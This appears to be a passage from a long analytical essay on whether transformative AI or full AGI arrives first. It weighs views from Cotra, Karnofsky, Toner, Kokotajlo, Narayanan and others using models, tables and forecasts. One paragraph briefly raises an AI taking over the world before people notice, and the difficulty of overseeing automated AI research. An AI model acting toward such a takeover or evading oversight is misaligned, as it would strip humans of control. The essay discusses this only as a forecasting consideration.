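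Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It consists of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These systems would outclass a virtual professional at science and engineering. They could still fall short of full AGI, because they could be weaker in other fields and a Nobel Prize winner is not always the best in the field.

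The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge then designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while getting feedback. The standard is close to Kokotajlo's, since it compares the AI with a professional and sets no price. The training period gives the AI a fair chance to learn job-specific knowledge, and because the judge chooses the work, a developer can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. But a few days cover only one or two jobs, so it would take many judges and trials to show that a system could do nearly all remote work.

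### Many services in place of one system

All of these concepts suggest a single artificial worker. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could reach the same results without one. In his alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, developers would keep building systems for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a component, and would combine them to do larger jobs. The services would become "comprehensive" because some of them would develop new services to meet needs that no existing system could.

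Four specialised AI services could together do a tax adviser's job. One reads the client's documents, another calculates what the client owes, a third looks for errors and a fourth explains the result in plain language. The client gets what a virtual professional would have provided, although none of the four could do the whole job. Cotra accepted a similar possibility when she told Filan that a set of specialised models might transform the world before anyone could train a single model to do it. She counted it as a reason why transformative AI might come sooner than she had forecast.

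The main objection is that general systems may be better at such work. Much professional skill lies in connecting one part of a job with another, as when an adviser remembers a client's remark about moving abroad and sees what it means for this year's tax return. Such information gets lost when work passes between specialists. A second, weaker argument is that errors build up. If a job takes fifty steps and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, the whole job goes right only about 61% of the time. But the same is true of a single model doing all fifty steps, and a separate checking service may catch mistakes that the model would miss in its own work.

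Since 2019, developers have found that one large language model can translate, summarise and write code, without a separately trained system for each task. This counts against Drexler's picture of how AI would develop. But many AI products now combine several models with search engines, calculators and other software, and split long jobs among several agents. That is closer to his picture, though the parts are far more general than he had in mind.

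Whether his services would amount to AGI depends on whether AGI must be a single system. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* allows AGI to be "many AI systems working together, or one unified system". If full AGI must be one system, the services could do all the world's remote work without full AGI ever arriving, because nobody had a reason to build it.

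## The case that transformative AI comes first

Transformative AI could come first even if developers never build the services that Drexler described. AI must match the best human even at the task it does worst to count as full AGI, but it could transform society once it can do enough of the tasks that matter most. If AI improves unevenly, it could master those tasks and start transforming society years before it masters the last one. Todd likes the term "transformative AI" partly because it covers this possibility. He writes that a system could be amazing at scientific research and still be unable to do most other jobs.

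### The condition for the order

The writers who make this argument don't spell out exactly when it succeeds, but a condition follows from the definitions. Let m(t) be the date when AI first matches the best human at cognitive task t. Full AGI arrives at the latest of these dates:

F = max m(t), over every cognitive task t.

A sufficient task set is a set of tasks whose automation would be enough to transform the world, even if AI failed at everything else. There may be several such sets, and they may include physical tasks. Let d(t) be the date when AI can do task t well enough and cheaply enough for the purpose. A set S is complete when AI can do the last task in it, and the ability to transform the world arrives with the first complete set:

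C = min over S of [max d(t), over every t in S].

If the world then takes an adoption lag of L years to change, the transformation arrives at C + L. Transformative AI comes first if

C + L < F, or equivalently L < F − C.

So transformative AI comes first only if the lag is shorter than the gap between the two capability dates. The main reason to expect a gap is that adding a task to the list of cognitive tasks can only make F later, while finding another sufficient set can only make C earlier.

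The argument usually depends on the assumption that full AGI would itself be able to transform the world. If so, the complete list of cognitive tasks is a sufficient set, and C can't be later than F. The assumption fails if full AGI is too expensive to run in large numbers, or if every route to transformation also needs capable robots. C could then fall after F, and full AGI would come first however quickly people adopted AI. Someone who dates transformative AI by when the software exists, as Cotra does, sets L to zero, so under the assumption transformative AI can't come after full AGI.

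Three cases show how the order depends on both the gap and the lag. The dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Sufficient set complete | Last task matched | Gap | Lag | World transformed | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2036 | 6 years | 4 years | 2034 | Transformative AI, by two years |
| 2030 | 2036 | 6 years | 8 years | 2038 | Full AGI, by two years |
| 2030 | 2031 | 1 year | 2 years | 2032 | Full AGI, by one year |

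Fast adoption alone isn't enough for transformative AI to come first. In the last case, the economy adapts to AI in only two years, which would be extremely quick, but full AGI still comes first because AI masters the last task so soon after the important ones.

Someone unsure of both might think the gap is equally likely to be 1, 6 or 11 years, and the lag 2, 4 or 8. If the two are independent, transformative AI comes first in five of the nine combinations, or about 56% of the time, even though the average gap is more than a year longer than the average lag.

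### Candidates for a sufficient set

Karnofsky's candidate is a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which he introduced in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He defined it as AI, whether one system or a collection, that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. He wanted to drop some "unnecessary baggage" from the debate over AGI, because he thought something narrower would be plenty to make this the most important century in history.

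Computers already help with innovation, but its pace is still limited by the number of human minds, which grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. The systems would have ideas, including ideas for making more and better systems, which would then have more ideas. Because the systems could copy themselves, they would only need to be as good as people at this work to speed it up enormously.

Karnofsky imagined PASTA emerging from several types of AI system rather than from a single deliberate project. Developers would train some systems to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether a paper was original or contained errors, and "manager" systems to allocate the work. Each type could earn its own revenue. Eventually some set of them would do everything in science and technology that used to require a person.

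In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Karnofsky suggests that transformative AI could arrive before AI makes low-skilled workers unemployable. If AI replaced America's roughly three million truck drivers, they would find other jobs. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every paid task, including intricate manual work and caring for people who want human company. Lasting mass unemployment, much like full AGI, would therefore require AI to do well even at the tasks where it is weakest. PASTA, meaning AI that automates scientific and technological advancement, might not need the same motor control or social skill.

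Full AGI already excludes manual work, so only part of that difference affects it. Poor social skills could delay full AGI, at least where people use those skills over a video call, but poor manual dexterity could not. PASTA is more demanding in one respect, since science involves building apparatus and running experiments. A system could match every expert at work done through a screen and still fall short of PASTA because it relied on human technicians.

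Automating AI research requires less than AGI does, since most of the work is writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. Todd thinks this could happen before anyone creates AI that can do most other jobs, and he gives it about a 25% chance before 2029. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%.

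But automating AI research would bring about a second industrial revolution only through what the improved systems went on to do, and Todd thinks fully general AI could follow soon after the automation. Automated AI research might therefore bring full AGI forward by almost as much as it does transformative AI. This makes it good evidence that transformative AI could come soon, but weaker evidence that it would come well before full AGI.

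The broad remote work done by Cotra's virtual professional covers a much wider range of tasks than AI research. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that something like a drop-in remote worker may exist at some point. But she questions whether it will arrive before other kinds of AI have radically transformed everything else. She expects organisations that can change their processes to suit AI to have the advantage, especially new ones with few old habits to unlearn.

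### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI can change how fast a job gets done without being better than people at every part of it. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains this by imagining what would happen to a sector if it lost all its human workers, or if it lost all its machines instead.

If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. If farmers lost their machines instead, output would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra uses losses of this kind to define three thresholds for AI. Y(H, A) is a sector's output with both humans and AI, Y(0, A) is its output with AI alone, and Y(H, 0) is its output with humans alone.

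- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0. AI can keep the work going without people, however slowly.
- Parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0). Losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A). Removing the people makes the sector more productive, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer's play.

Suppose that an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff and AI together, 20 with the staff alone and 30 with the AI alone. It has passed parity. Losing its staff would still reduce its progress by 70%, because they remain better at many important subtasks, which the AI would do badly. But the company is already making progress five times as fast as it could with its staff alone. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research is stricter than parity. It requires that the leading company would slow down by less than 25% if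 it fired all its technical staff, so in this example the AI alone would have to make more than 75 units of progress a year.

Parity doesn't guarantee a large acceleration, however. If the staff alone made 90 units of progress, the AI alone 91 and the two together 100, the company would be at parity but only 11% faster than with staff alone. Cotra nonetheless expects parity in AI research to speed up progress massively, because she thinks the field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with thousands today.

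She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. She wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had, although her best guess is that today's agents, left to themselves, would get stuck and research would stop within weeks. It will be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to barely adequate AI. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and she thinks supremacy would come within a year after that. Taken literally, these estimates mean parity by about 2030 and supremacy by about 2031. She expects AI production, including chips, factories and power plants, to pass the same thresholds later, mainly as people install AI in more places and build enough robots for it to control.

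In February 2026 Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that TED-AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She thought the world would probably have "already accelerated and changed" by then, as narrower and weaker systems spread. This comes close to saying that transformative AI comes first, but she didn't claim that the economy would already be growing at the transformative rate. She expected things to go much faster after TED-AI, which could use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, the AI and robots might be able to make more of themselves without help. By the standard of tenfold growth, her account is compatible with transformative AI arriving shortly before or shortly after TED-AI.

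Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also allow for a short gap. According to a summary attached to her January post in Planned Obsolescence, she gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of the year and TED-AI a 5% chance. A TED-AI could do AI research at least as well as the best researchers, so nearly every future with TED-AI by that deadline should also have automated research. TED-AI would therefore arrive by the deadline in about half of the futures where research automation does. Those are the fastest futures, and the gap could be longer if progress is slower. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by March her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. That is a reason to expect automated research sooner, but it is little evidence of how quickly AI will master everything else.

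### Why the weakest task may come late

The gap will be long only if AI remains uneven, or "jagged". Todd reports that Toner expects it to stay extremely jagged long into the transformation. In her talk, Toner gives several reasons this might happen, including that some tasks are easier to train on than others. Developers can train AI by trial and error wherever they can check the answers, which has produced rapid progress in mathematics and programming. It's much harder to score a business strategy, or a plan for which summer camps three children should attend.

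Some jobs also depend on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in the code, but one of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through several awkward university websites, with guidance that is partly out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. Toner also points out that scientists can use AI where nobody is trying to mislead it, while a military system will face adversaries who try to do so.

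Even work that people can do remotely may depend on experience in the physical world. Toner's husband, a chemist, once worked with a senior scientist who had decades of laboratory experience. That scientist could in theory have advised on an experiment over a video call, which would count as a cognitive task on the usual definition. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing this well if it had never done hands-on tinkering. If she is right, slow progress on physical skills could delay full AGI as well as robotics.

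Toner presents this as a possibility and says that people who expect the jaggedness to go away might be right. She also thinks persistent jaggedness is consistent with severe disruption in the short run, and with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run. Researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure jaggedness, although *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one.

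If AI stays jagged, it could be far above the best humans at most tasks for years before it matches them at the tasks it does worst. As a simple model, suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks, and the dates when AI matches the best human at each are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three years. The last date will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations, or nearly ten years, after the average one. When AGI arrived, AI would already have been ahead at about half of the tasks for at least that long.

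In the same model, transformative AI would arrive well before full AGI only if a small set of tasks is sufficient for it and AI's progress is spread over a long period. AI would typically master a random set of 20 tasks about four years before it mastered all 1,000, but a set of 100 only about two years before. If the standard deviation were one year, those gaps would shrink to about 1.4 years and nine months.

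In practice, the important tasks aren't a random selection, because developers work hardest on abilities that customers will pay for and have little reason to make an AI excel at cryptic crosswords. Many tasks in a sufficient set may also require only competence. Both considerations make the gap longer than it is in the model.

Still, AI that is far better than people at most tasks won't necessarily be transformative. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades and at chess for many years without causing another industrial revolution. Whether transformative AI arrives before AGI depends on which tasks AI still can't do and how much other work has to wait for them.

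### Whether a few missing abilities could block every route

The strongest objection to this case is that all the sufficient sets of abilities may include the same few that AI lacks. Suppose that PASTA, automated AI research and broad remote work each have a 40% chance of being within AI's reach by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one is within reach would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three depended on one missing ability, the probability would be only 40%. Once AI gained that ability, it might also master most of the remaining cognitive tasks, so full AGI could follow before the economy had time to change.

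One candidate is the ability to learn from very few examples, which researchers call sample efficiency. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives human examples such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule in an ARC-AGI visual puzzle, learning a new job and spotting the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. It leaves open whether these are all basically the same skill, and suggests that "sample efficiency" is probably a crude label for several intertwined abilities.

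AI has progressed unevenly on these examples, which suggests it can master some without the others. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had verified scores of about 98% on the first version of the puzzles. Earlier that year, Todd and Cotra both still considered learning on the job a serious weakness. But developers may have achieved the high scores by training AI extensively, so the scores don't show that AI can learn quickly from a little experience.

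Karnofsky regards incomplete automation as the weakest point in his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers AI that automates 99% of the work needed for scientific progress. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% could then hold back everything else. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar point, citing the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that even producing ideas includes steps that can become bottlenecks. How much such steps would slow growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace them.

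Karnofsky replies that the extreme automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, because each helps to make more of the others. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how AI could do all this without hitting bottlenecks.

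Employers could also reorganise work to avoid AI's weak points. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that while AI's worst-case performance remains below human level, there may be large economic incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to divide. For example, if AI has a 99% chance of success at each of nine steps of a job and a 50% chance at the tenth, it will complete the whole job about 46% of the time. If a person takes over the tenth step and succeeds 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 90%.

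Dividing up work is easiest for routine jobs, where the employer knows the steps in advance and can find out which one AI gets wrong. Original research is harder to divide up because nobody knows beforehand which steps a project will need, and there are few past examples to learn from. If AI can't learn quickly from limited experience, that could hold back both PASTA and automated AI research, leaving human researchers to set the pace.

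## The cases that full AGI comes first or at the same time

Full AGI comes first if adoption takes longer than AI's progress from mastering enough tasks to be transformative to mastering every cognitive task. This can happen because that progress is very fast or because adoption is very slow, so people who expect an explosion of AI progress and people who expect decades of slow adjustment can both expect full AGI first. There is also a case that AGI and its effects will arrive at about the same time.

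### AI research automates itself

The argument for a short gap begins with AI research, because progress there could give AI the abilities it lacks elsewhere. Kokotajlo makes this argument in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December post about its forecasting model. He finds it especially plausible that current AI is limited by its weakness at continual learning and the amount of data it needs, but he isn't sure that AI has to overcome either limitation to automate AI research. Much larger versions of today's systems, trained on more varied and far longer tasks, might manage all or almost all of it. They could make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of every deployed agent, and for the inability to learn on the job by updating their weights regularly. He thinks that once research had sped up, the new methods AI still needs would soon follow.

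If he is right, AI could have serious gaps when this process starts and almost none when it ends. The project's model estimates how long the process would take. It simulates software research at a leading AI company, which passes these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the model tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's coding staff | Alone, it is as productive as today's human coders without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
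| Superhuman AI researcher | Make the company's human researchers obsolete | It also chooses research as well as a staff who were all as skilled as the top researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceed the best researcher | Its lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
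| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The forecast for the automated coder relies on METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of coding task it can complete, timed by how long a skilled person takes. The forecast extends the trend in these horizons and is based on a guess about what horizon an automated coder would need. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the milestone, and for help from AI itself, which would bring it forward. It also allows growth to be faster than exponential, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Kokotajlo is nervous about relying so much on this one trend, partly because nobody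 knows whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. The test for an automated coder is Cotra's parity applied to coding, since the AI without human coders has to keep up with the human coders without AI.

An automated coder still leaves people to decide what to try. The project calls that skill research taste, which includes setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters because experiments use computing power however quickly someone writes the code. If a company has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month, faster programming helps until the code for all 100 is ready on time. After that, the company needs to get more computing power or choose better experiments. So the step from automated coder to superhuman researcher is quick if the AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste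 improves fast. It is slow if there is too little computing power to use most of the extra code.

Once AI does all the research, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste again. But good ideas also become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The pace depends on which effect is stronger. Let T be the time it takes to double the amount by which AI multiplies the speed of research, and suppose that each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

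T(1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1)) = T(1 − b^n)/(1 − b), if b is not 1.

If the first doubling takes six months and b is exactly 1, ten doublings take five years. They take about 19 months if b is 0.7, and about 13 years if b is 1.2. When b is below 1, infinitely many doublings would take a finite time (20 months if b is 0.7), so progress would keep accelerating until it neared the limits of intelligence.

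The forecasts behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. In the newer model, with the median settings of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, b is about 1.2 when taste is the only thing improving, so an explosion driven by taste alone would slow down. His settings are uncertain enough that doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing computing power also makes progress faster than b implies. The results range from superintelligence within months of a superhuman researcher to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

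In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The model's estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised them because AI companies could shift to research that needs less computing power, and because the model leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

If nothing less capable than an automated coder could begin the transformation, and the world then took at least a year to change, these odds imply that superintelligence would come before the transformation in at least 30% of the futures that contain an automated coder. If the world took at least three years, the figure would be at least 60%. But the 60% figure overstates the case for AGI first, because part of Lifland's upward adjustment comes from automation of the economy, and an economy that was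 automating its factories would already be transforming.

Superintelligence in the model also isn't quite full AGI. Its tests cover 95% of remote jobs, and an AI could pass them while failing at the other 5% and at things nobody does for a living. The AI Futures Project also calls its translation from skill at AI research into general ability "very rough". This is a large caveat for full AGI, because the last cognitive task AI masters may have little to do with AI research.

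Kokotajlo had long expected little warning from the economy. In the 2021 discussion that he started, one participant predicted that the 2020s and even the 2030s would look economically ordinary. Kokotajlo agreed about the 2030s, but said he didn't expect growth to accelerate "until it's already too late", meaning too late for people to do much about the outcome. By then, for instance, an AI might have taken over the world. A takeover would be transformative on any broad definition, so his remark supports AGI arriving first mainly if the test is tenfold growth. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a related warning from a report on automated AI research, that faster progress would make it harder for people, including executives and policymakers, to notice what was happening and intervene.

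The best reply is that automated research might improve AI mainly where AI is already strong. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference. He says an AI that "builds its own successor" might only be testing thousands of small changes and keeping those that work, which software has done for years. At the other extreme, it might replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects near-term self-improvement to help with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

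Narayanan also thought that language models were nowhere near the "eureka moments" of human science. The recent mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues describe make that view harder to defend, but they fit his broader distinction, because mathematicians can check a proof. If automated research works mostly on checkable tasks, it could widen the gap between AI's best and worst abilities, giving transformative AI more time to arrive before full AGI.

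The AI Futures model doesn't rule out full AGI arriving before transformative AI or at the same time. The project estimated how quickly AI's research taste improves from how fast AI has passed through the human range on various measures. Those measures cover skills that somebody knew how to score, and AI may improve fastest at those. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast AI will take off than on when takeoff will begin, and he calls the whole phenomenon very poorly understood.

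This case would look weaker if a company had an automated coder for several years while people still clearly beat its AI at long, messy projects, or if AI revenue boomed well before TED-AI. The project's rough cross-check starts with the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025 and extends its growth of 4.1-fold a year. Revenue then reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It would pass $10 trillion about 20 months earlier, which would be hard to miss. The project admits that the exercise is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off.

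### The economy takes decades to absorb AI

Full AGI could also come first because society changes slowly. In AI as Normal Technology, an essay and later a newsletter, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They accept that AI could transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and they predict slow change without expecting AI's capabilities to stop improving. Neither a disappointing model nor a laboratory breakthrough is therefore evidence about whether they are right.

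They start from the theory of how innovations spread, which separates the invention of a technology from the products built on it and from their adoption. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, divides the process into four stages and uses software development as the example. Each has its own limits:

| Stage | Example in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Better language models | Computing power, cost, and the need for data from real use |
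| Products and applications | Coding agents | Reliability, and fitting the product into existing systems |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct agents | The time users need to learn |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team gets its own custom software | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

Better models speed up the early stages more than the late ones. The standard example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. The benefits came once they realised that they could send power wherever they needed it and lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. This also required new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan says the process took 40 years. He expects a "drop-in"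 AI worker to disappoint employers just as replacing only the engine disappointed factory owners, and says that adaptation has not really started even in software development, where people took up AI early.

Some of the delay comes from unreliable products. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Accuracy and reliability can differ because an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail at random on 30% of its attempts at any task. An employer can hand over the tasks that the first kind of agent has mastered, but somebody has to check everything the second kind does.

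Other delays come from outside the software. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan suggests that developers of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents must wait for their systems to fail in real use and learn from those failures, while customers may not want to be the test subjects. New medical treatments need clinical trials that can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. An AI that matched the best medical researcher at every cognitive task would still have to wait for the results. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because institutions find it hard to coordinate a change.

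Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that society can keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that business incentives and regulation should both encourage this. They regard their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, so the lag they expect is partly one they hope people will choose. A country that chose differently might have a shorter lag.

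They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy. Asked whether AGI could eventually raise growth to 10% a year, they answer "maybe", and expect the weakest sectors to hold back the rest. They point out that growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. On their view, the world could change as much as it did then without ever meeting Cotra's tenfold test.

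#### What this implies for full AGI

In the 2026 restatement, Narayanan says that AGI in one economic sense already exists, because today's models could do a wide range of valuable work once people have dealt with the obstacles to using them. He expects dealing with them to take a couple of decades, so AGI in this sense would come about that long before transformative AI.

Narayanan thinks humanlike AI is still a very long way off, and *AGI is not a milestone* says that AI's transformative effects will probably be felt "long before" it is humanlike or superhuman in every respect. So under the strong definition of AGI, the two best-known defenders of slow adoption appear to expect transformative AI to come first. Someone who expects full AGI first has to accept their account of the lag but predict faster progress in capabilities than they do. For example, if AI in 2026 can already do enough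 to transform the economy and the change takes 20 years, it would be complete in about 2046. Most people who expect TED-AI in the 2030s would think full AGI likely to arrive before then.

*AI as normal technology* can even be read as describing that future. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan foresees human chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. According to the post, it is hard to imagine such systems falling far short of AGI. If people kept them as advisers and didn't change how firms are structured, very general AI could exist for years in an economy much like today's.

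The 2021 prediction that the 2030s would look ordinary relied on a comparison with the internet. In 1990 the largest American companies included General Motors, Ford and General Electric, and three decades later internet companies topped the list. An index fund of technology shares had risen by 734% since 2004, compared with 294% for the broader S&P 500, and almost everyone now used computers every day. Yet economic growth over the previous two decades had been the slowest in more than a century, as the participant who drew the comparison pointed out. The same participant expected AI products to become just as common and profitable without replacing human labour in general.

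This shows that a technology can reach nearly everyone and enrich its makers without raising growth. It is weaker evidence that full AGI would do the same, because the internet helps people work but cannot take over a job. The participant expected calm mainly because automating labour is hard. That is a reason to expect both AGI and transformative AI to come late, but we can infer little from it about how the economy would respond once AI could do all cognitive work.

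#### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

A full AGI could do much of the work needed to adopt it, since it would match the best humans at planning a reorganisation, writing the software that connects old systems, training staff and drafting new regulations. With earlier general-purpose technologies such as the electric motor, people had to do this work at human speed, so the 40 years that factories took to adopt electric motors may be a poor guide. This is probably the best reply to the normal-technology view. But clinical trials would still take time, and voters and managers could still refuse to hand over control.

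The reply weakens the claim that change will be slow more than the claim that full AGI comes first. If only full AGI can do all the work of adoption, the economy will change quickly, but only after full AGI arrives, so AGI still comes first by a few years at most. If weaker AI can do most of that work, it would shorten the lag much sooner, and transformative AI might come first.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that self-improvement might be possible and might bring some sudden effects, even if wide adoption remained slow. In 2026 Narayanan described their framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. That condition makes the view harder to test, because a defender could call any surprise the discontinuity.

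Software development probably offers the earliest fair test of the claim that adaptation takes decades. Narayanan speculates that adaptation there might end software companies as people know them, with each business using AI to make its own programs. If a change that large happened within five years, the claim would be hard to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If those predictions clearly failed, that would suggest that the two men underestimate how far AI can surpass people, but it wouldn't show that firms and laws adapt any faster.

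### One moment for every definition

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argues that most useful definitions of AGI will be met at about the same time, and that AI's effects on the world will also begin then. If he is right, the long disputes over how to define AGI matter little, and AGI and its effects will arrive together.

*Toward Better AI Milestones*, an older post on his blog Second Thoughts, suggests why this might be true. Written when GPT-4 was a leading model, it names four abilities AI still needed before it could have a large effect on the world: exploring a problem by trial and revision, long-term memory, creative insight and robust reasoning. A system without them could still pass tests that stand in for real work. GPT-4, for example, could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability to practise law. An AI would need all four abilities to handle most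 change requests for a large open-source project, and at least exploration, memory and insight to write a good novel.

The argument holds even if the four abilities arrive at different times. If AI gains them in 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2034, any job that needs all four stays out of reach until 2034, and so does any definition of AGI that requires all four. If most valuable work is like this, AI will impress people for years while changing little, then meet the definitions and have its large effects in the same year. The effects will come first if much valuable work needs only one or two of the abilities, or if employers can divide jobs so that people supply the missing ones.

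Toner grants in a 2026 essay that something like this once seemed plausible. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. Its abilities have instead been jagged, which she thinks makes large gaps between the definitions likely. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. She says the definitions looked like a single point from a distance, but now that AI is among them, they have turned out to be far apart. Narayanan makes much the same point by describing explorers who can call their destination "Hawaii" until they get close enough to need the names of the islands.

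Newman could use the word "useful" to defend his claim, by saying that a definition which an AI satisfied in 2025, without much happening, has turned out not to be useful. But this risks making the argument circular. If a definition counts as useful only when it marks the start of large effects, then useful definitions coincide with those effects automatically, and the claim is not a prediction. To make it one, Newman would have to name the definitions in advance and describe them in terms of ability.

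Toner's essay also casts doubt on whether the effects would all start at the same time. She lists several milestones that could each bring a different upheaval, and they might not happen in the same year. Automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses, and AI that can supply its own energy and chips would no longer need humans.

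Recent results in mathematics also count against the view that full AGI and transformative AI will arrive together. *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposed new theorems as a milestone and guessed that reaching it would probably take progress on all the missing abilities, especially creative insight. AI has since produced a lot of new mathematics without becoming general by Genewein and colleagues' standard, so at least one ability that seemed to depend on all the others has arrived before the rest.

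Full AGI was always likely to coincide only roughly with Newman's moment, when AI gains the abilities that most important work requires. Full AGI also requires AI to match the best human at the most obscure tasks, and tenfold growth depends on adoption. Even if Newman is right about his moment, either full AGI or the transformed economy could come next.

It may be hard to see the moment while it is happening. Second Thoughts points out that if AI could resolve open requests on software projects, people would use it to do so, leaving open only the ones it can't handle. Its measured success rate on open requests would therefore stay near zero however good it became. Jobs would likewise shift towards what AI cannot do. One remedy is to count the share of *completed* requests that AI handled without human help, although this shows progress only after the fact.

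Such a count could help test the argument. Suppose AI came to complete nearly all software requests by itself, but several years later businesses still didn't trust it to manage an executive's correspondence or decide which angry customers deserve a refund. Those tasks are also among the post's milestones, and they depend heavily on memory and on resisting people who try to trick the system. A delay that long would be strong evidence against a single moment. If AI instead reached most of the remaining milestones within a year or two of each other, and businesses began to reorganise around it at the same time, Newman's view would look much better than it does now.

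## How close AI is to the best humans across cognitive tasks

How close together AI reaches its last milestones depends partly on how far its weakest abilities lag behind its strongest. To show that an AI had matched the best human at even one task, a tester would need to find that person, give them and the AI the same instructions, tools and time, and have judges score the results without knowing which were the AI's. Hardly any benchmarks do this. Most compare AI with an answer key, average people or competent experts. An AI that loses to average people is clearly not a full AGI, but beating them is only weak evidence that it is one.

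### Mathematics and persuasion

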